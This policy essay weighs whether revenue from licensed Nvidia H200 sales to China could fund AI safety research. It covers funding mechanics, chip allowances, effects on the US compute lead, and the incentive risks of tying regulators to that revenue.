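Suppose Congress had reserved chip money for a research programme that costs $100 million a year and needs to promise its staff five years of work, though in fact Congress hasn't.

With $600 million from a single good quarter, the programme could run for the full five years even if no more chips were sold to China. It would set aside about $463 million at the start, which at 4% interest covers five yearly payments of $100 million. At the lower customs value it would have $360 million, enough for $78 million a year. This only works if the law lets the programme keep unspent money. If that money went back to the Treasury each September, the programme would have six times what it needed in the first year and, without further sales, nothing in the second.

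If such a quarter happened every year, the safest approach would be to sign a grant only once all the money for it was in the bank. A bad year would then mean fewer new grants, but researchers already at work would keep their jobs.

The $3.6 billion raised if every licensed chip were delivered could be put into an endowment. At a 4% return, it would yield $145 million a year without spending the capital, though inflation would gradually reduce what that income could buy.

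The government may also have to refund tariff money. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, refunds from May to September 2026 reached $134 billion, while gross customs receipts were $119 billion (Baranovsky 2026, *$134B in U.S. Tariff Refunds vs. $119B Collected Since May*). The chip tariff rests on a different law, but a cautious programme would still not spend the money until the two-year limit for refund suits had passed, so duty paid in October 2026 might not fund a salary until late 2028.

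The 0.1% levy needs much less planning. It would raise about four times the programme's cost, and still twice the cost if Nvidia's revenue halved. Congress could also set the budget first and divide it among the payers, as New York does with its AI developers. To raise $100 million from Nvidia's $424 billion of revenue this year, the rate would be 0.024%, or about $6 on a $25,000 chip. If revenue halved, the rate would double to about $12 a chip and the research funding would stay the same.

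## Would selling chips to fund safety make AI safer?

A small, capped sale of older chips might make AI safer if the charge on it paid for safety research that wouldn't otherwise happen. The sales that the US government has licensed are a much worse deal. They could raise China's computing power by more than a quarter if the Chinese government let all the chips in, and none of the money is reserved for research.

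The best case for the trade is that safety research is cheap enough for a government to fund a lot of it by selling a little access. The 25% charge brings in up to $6,250 a chip. At that rate, 16,000 H200s would pay for a $100 million programme for a year, and BIS has licensed 36 times that many.

Selling chips to fund safety research would make AI safer only if the extra chips did little harm, the government did not cut its other safety funding in response, and researchers lacked something that money could buy. Sales would also have to stay small, even after they began to fund something popular.

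### How many chips the rules allow

CNAS estimates that the cap in the January 2026 rule would allow China about 850,000 H200s, or computing power equal to about 890,000 once AMD's MI325X chips are included. The cap depends on US sales, which Nvidia doesn't publish, so CNAS started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. It estimated from the H200's release date that about two million of these were H200s, and added the equivalent of 97,000 more for AMD. It then counted 85% of the total as US sales and halved that to get the cap.

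Two of these steps are rough. The 85% comes from data on where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025, and the two million is inferred from dates. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s, China's allowance would be about 680,000. CNAS assumed that BIS would license only the two chips subject to the tariff, but estimated that the allowance would be 2.3 million if BIS licensed every newly eligible chip.

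CNAS describes the allowance of 890,000 chips as roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. Its figure for Chinese output, equivalent to 390,000 H200s, is the average of two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to about 230,000 H200s. Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of a newer model, equivalent to about 550,000 H200s. The allowance is therefore between 1.6 and 3.9 times Chinese output, depending on the forecast.

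The licence records give a partial check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that BIS approved more than 879,000 chips. This is close to 890,000 partly by luck, since the records count chips of different strengths. Far fewer chips have been delivered. At $25,000 each, Nvidia's licensed sales up to October 2026 would cover at most about 136,000 H200s.

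### What the chips would do to the US lead

In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) argues that the number of chips matters far more than the chip model. The H200 is only about 30% more powerful than the Ascend 910C, and a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. White House officials reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system matched Nvidia's NVL72, according to a December letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). But Huawei's system needs 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, which is a problem for China because it can't make enough chips.

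Phillips-Robins cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if nothing stopped it. That would cut the US advantage in installed AI computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. If China bought only a couple of hundred thousand chips, most of the advantage would remain.

CNAS says US computing power has been tripling each year, so a tenfold lead is worth roughly 25 months of growth. By the middle smuggling estimate that Feith cited, China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100.

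| H200s sold | Charge, at most | Increase in China's computing power | US lead lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | $100 million | 1% | 3 days |
| 200,000 | $1.25 billion | 10% | 1 month |
| 580,000 | $3.6 billion | 29% | 3 months |
| 890,000 | $5.6 billion | 45% | 4 months |
| 2 million | $12.5 billion | 101% | 8 months |

I wouldn't trust these figures to better than a factor of two, mainly because China's total is so uncertain. They also measure the lead in computing power, which is longer than the lead in models. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) put Chinese models several months behind American ones in June 2026. Chinese developers narrow the gap by using efficient methods and, according to Feith, by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

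CNAS opposes the sales but accepts that the US lead would still widen if exports stayed fixed while US computing power kept tripling. It says this growth reduces the harm from the sales but doesn't remove it. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, and a one-off sale gives China 5 more. The US lead drops from 10 times to about 6.7 times. A year later, the United States has 300 units. If China's original 10 units have grown to 20, the sale brings its total to 25 and the US lead is 12 times. Without the sale, the lead would have been 15 times.

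Safety also depends on how capable the models are, not only on the size of the lead. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if another country has a more capable one. CNAS calculated that 890,000 H200s would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of January 2026.

Some sales would add less than the table implies, because they would replace chips that Chinese companies already smuggle or rent abroad. Phillips-Robins expected this of many chips if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands. This argument is weaker now that the November 2026 rules restrict renting.

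Jensen Huang goes further and says China already has all the computing power it needs to build dangerous models. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he said that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. He argued that China could do the same by using its plentiful electricity to run more of its weaker chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* partly supports him, finding that China could probably assemble enough chips to match the largest American training runs, though it would need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continued.

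Patel had two good replies. The first was that Anthropic reached this capability first and held the model back while American companies fixed the flaws it had found, so the lead gave defenders time. The second was that a million copies of a hacking model are more dangerous than a thousand, so computing power still matters after training. Huang also told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. But the Commerce Department had projected at most 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, according to an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Chinese developers don't sound well supplied. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

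Safety research wouldn't offset every kind of harm from chip sales, because better methods for controlling AI models wouldn't reduce the threat from a weapon that works as its owner intends. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that H200s would strengthen China's nuclear, cyber and drone forces, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*.

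### Would sales keep China reliant on American technology?

The administration has mainly defended the sales by arguing that they keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. The dependence comes from Nvidia's CUDA software, which the company has developed for nearly two decades and which engineers find hard to leave.

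Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that if they write software for Huawei's chips instead of American ones, the free models they publish will run best on Huawei's chips, and buyers in the Middle East and elsewhere will choose those chips too. Reliance on American chips could in theory also help with safety, because a country that needs them has a reason to accept American conditions on their use.

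In Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Janet Egan of CNAS grants that CUDA creates some lock-in but compares a chip to a generator. Once a customer has bought one, the maker can't control what it powers, and the customer can replace it with another brand. Anthropic moved most of its work from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and Google's without any political pressure, while Chinese companies are under a lot of pressure to switch. Egan thinks renting out computing power would give Washington more lasting influence, since Washington can switch off a rented service.

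Huang replies that switching takes a lot of work and gives worse results. He is probably right about small companies, but large developers can afford the engineers and matter most for the most dangerous models.

Beijing's behaviour is better evidence than either argument. Brookings says Chinese officials refused H200s largely because they no longer trust American supply, since Washington banned the H20 after Chinese companies had built on it. China made a similar choice in the early 2000s, when it began keeping Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments and accepted a worse card network until its own UnionPay could compete.

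Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter to October, so Brookings was somewhat premature in saying that American chip firms had no prospect of regaining their position there. Chinese companies evidently still want the chips, as Huang says. But their government decides whether they get them, and it seems to regard reliance on American chips as a danger. Each time Washington uses its leverage, as it did with the H20, it gives Beijing another reason to end that reliance.

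The reliance argument is also hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips. If China has plenty, it can manage without Nvidia, and if it can't manage without Nvidia, every chip the company sells adds a good deal to what China can do. Huang could reply that Chinese developers have enough chips to be dangerous but prefer Nvidia's. A mild preference, however, wouldn't make them accept safety conditions.

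John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, accepted that sales can prolong China's reliance on US chips, and proposed a compromise in the August 2025 letter. BIS would license only chips slightly better than China's own, and would limit China's total computing power to 10% of the US total. If Phillips-Robins is right about the size of the US lead, China was probably close to that limit already, so the proposal would have allowed only modest sales at first, and more as US computing power grew.

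### Could the sales make the rivalry less dangerous?

Some people think a calmer relationship with China would do more for safety than a longer American lead in AI. If each side fears that the other is about to win, both have a reason to skip testing. Huang told Patel that turning China into an enemy was unlikely to make the world safer, and that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion of the H20, raised the possibility that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it depended on chips made there.

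This view has some historical support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the Western system of technology controls during the Cold War, concludes that such controls will probably weaken over time. If so, the US lead is temporary, and the two countries will eventually need some kind of agreement whether or not Nvidia sells chips in the meantime.

On the other hand, a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to test its models. That only helps if its companies use the time for testing, and American companies are also racing each other.

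So far the chip sales haven't led to any cooperation on safety. Phillips-Robins noted that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China in return for the H200. Brookings cites the US Trade Representative as saying that chip controls weren't a major topic when Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026. Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the wider détente may trade long-term advantage for short-term stability.

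Phillips-Robins suggests that Washington release licences in small batches, each only after Beijing makes progress on something the United States wants, such as rare earth shipments. Officials could ask for safety testing of Chinese frontier models in the same way. A commitment to such testing might be worth more than the 25% fee if they could verify it.

### What is safety research short of?

AI safety research is limited partly by a lack of money. Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60. Many of the rest were presumably weak, but some probably deserved a grant.

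Good proposals and researchers to carry them out also seem scarce. When Coefficient Giving set aside $40 million for technical safety grants in early 2025, it said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide were working full time on technical AI safety. At $300,000 a person per year, including overheads, $100 million would employ about 330 more for a year. Growing the field by half that quickly would probably lower its standards, because new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them.

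Higher pay would help a public institute recruit. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to £145,000, and the leading AI companies can offer several times that. But some recruits would come from those companies' safety teams, and hiring them would make safety research more independent but add little to the total amount.

Inside AI companies, safety researchers' access to computing power depends on how managers divide the chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI was not short of money. A public fund can't change how a company divides its chips, but it can buy computing time for researchers elsewhere. With a 25% charge, it would take the revenue from four H200s sold to China to buy one for those researchers.

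Outside researchers also need models whose inner workings they can study. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argues that open models help researchers examine and improve AI safety. The best open models are Chinese, so selling chips to Chinese developers might give safety researchers better models to study, but it would also give those models to people who want to remove the safeguards.

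Time is harder to get with money than any of these. A doctoral student funded in 2027 may not finish until the early 2030s, which is too late if dangerous systems arrive before then. Selling chips reduces the time the United States has to be careful.

The smallest sale in the table could still be a good trade, but the case for selling weakens quickly as sales grow. If $100 million increased the field's work by only a tenth, it would add about five weeks of the whole field's effort each year, while the sale would shorten the lead by roughly three days. But $5.6 billion wouldn't pay for 56 times as much research, because there aren't enough people to do it, and selling the 890,000 chips would still shorten the lead by about four months.

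A levy of about 0.024% on everything Nvidia sells would raise the same $100 million as the small sale without reducing the lead.

### Who would want the sales to continue?

Critics in both parties fear that a government that earns money from licences will grant too many. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", as Axios reported in *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025). The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats, adds that officials might also hold up harmless sales by companies that refuse to pay.

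Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) calls the choice "all-in or all-out", because a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip that is too dangerous to sell any safer. That is too strict, because the danger depends on how many chips are sold, and money spent on research could reduce it. Its point about allies is stronger. Washington has asked the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales to China for security, and will find it harder to ask this while it profits from its own sales there. If ASML sold China better machines as a result, the loss could easily exceed anything in the table. Chatham House doesn't name an ally that has loosened its rules for this reason.

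The record so far doesn't show officials putting revenue above every other concern. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, though some of the other applications may still have been pending. Its November 2026 rules are a poor test of whether revenue influences officials, because they tightened limits on sales to foreign data centres, which carried no charge, and didn't change the H200 licences. Congress was close to cancelling those licences in December even though the tariff had raised up to $955 million, but that is only about 0.02% of annual federal revenue, too little to sway many votes.

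A research body that depended on the money would be hurt much more by losing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has tested models from DeepSeek. If H200 sales funded its staff's salaries, it would have a financial stake in what it found about Chinese developers' use of American chips. Kisin and Manela found that bank regulators are more lenient with banks whose fees they depend on. Baicker and Jacobson's *Finders Keepers* (2007) similarly found that American police responded to laws that let them keep property seized in drug cases, and that local governments offset part of the gain by cutting police budgets.

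Giving a safety programme a fixed budget rather than a percentage of chip sales could limit the problem by giving it less reason to defend those sales, as offshore oil funding suggests. The Land and Water Conservation Fund gets the same sum however much companies drill, and the Sierra Club, which backed the fund's 2020 law, still opposes new offshore drilling. Louisiana's coastal restoration money, by contrast, comes from a law that gives Gulf states 37.5% of certain offshore revenue. When the Biden administration paused new leases in 2021, the state's Democratic governor told a Senate committee that the pause threatened the restoration work.
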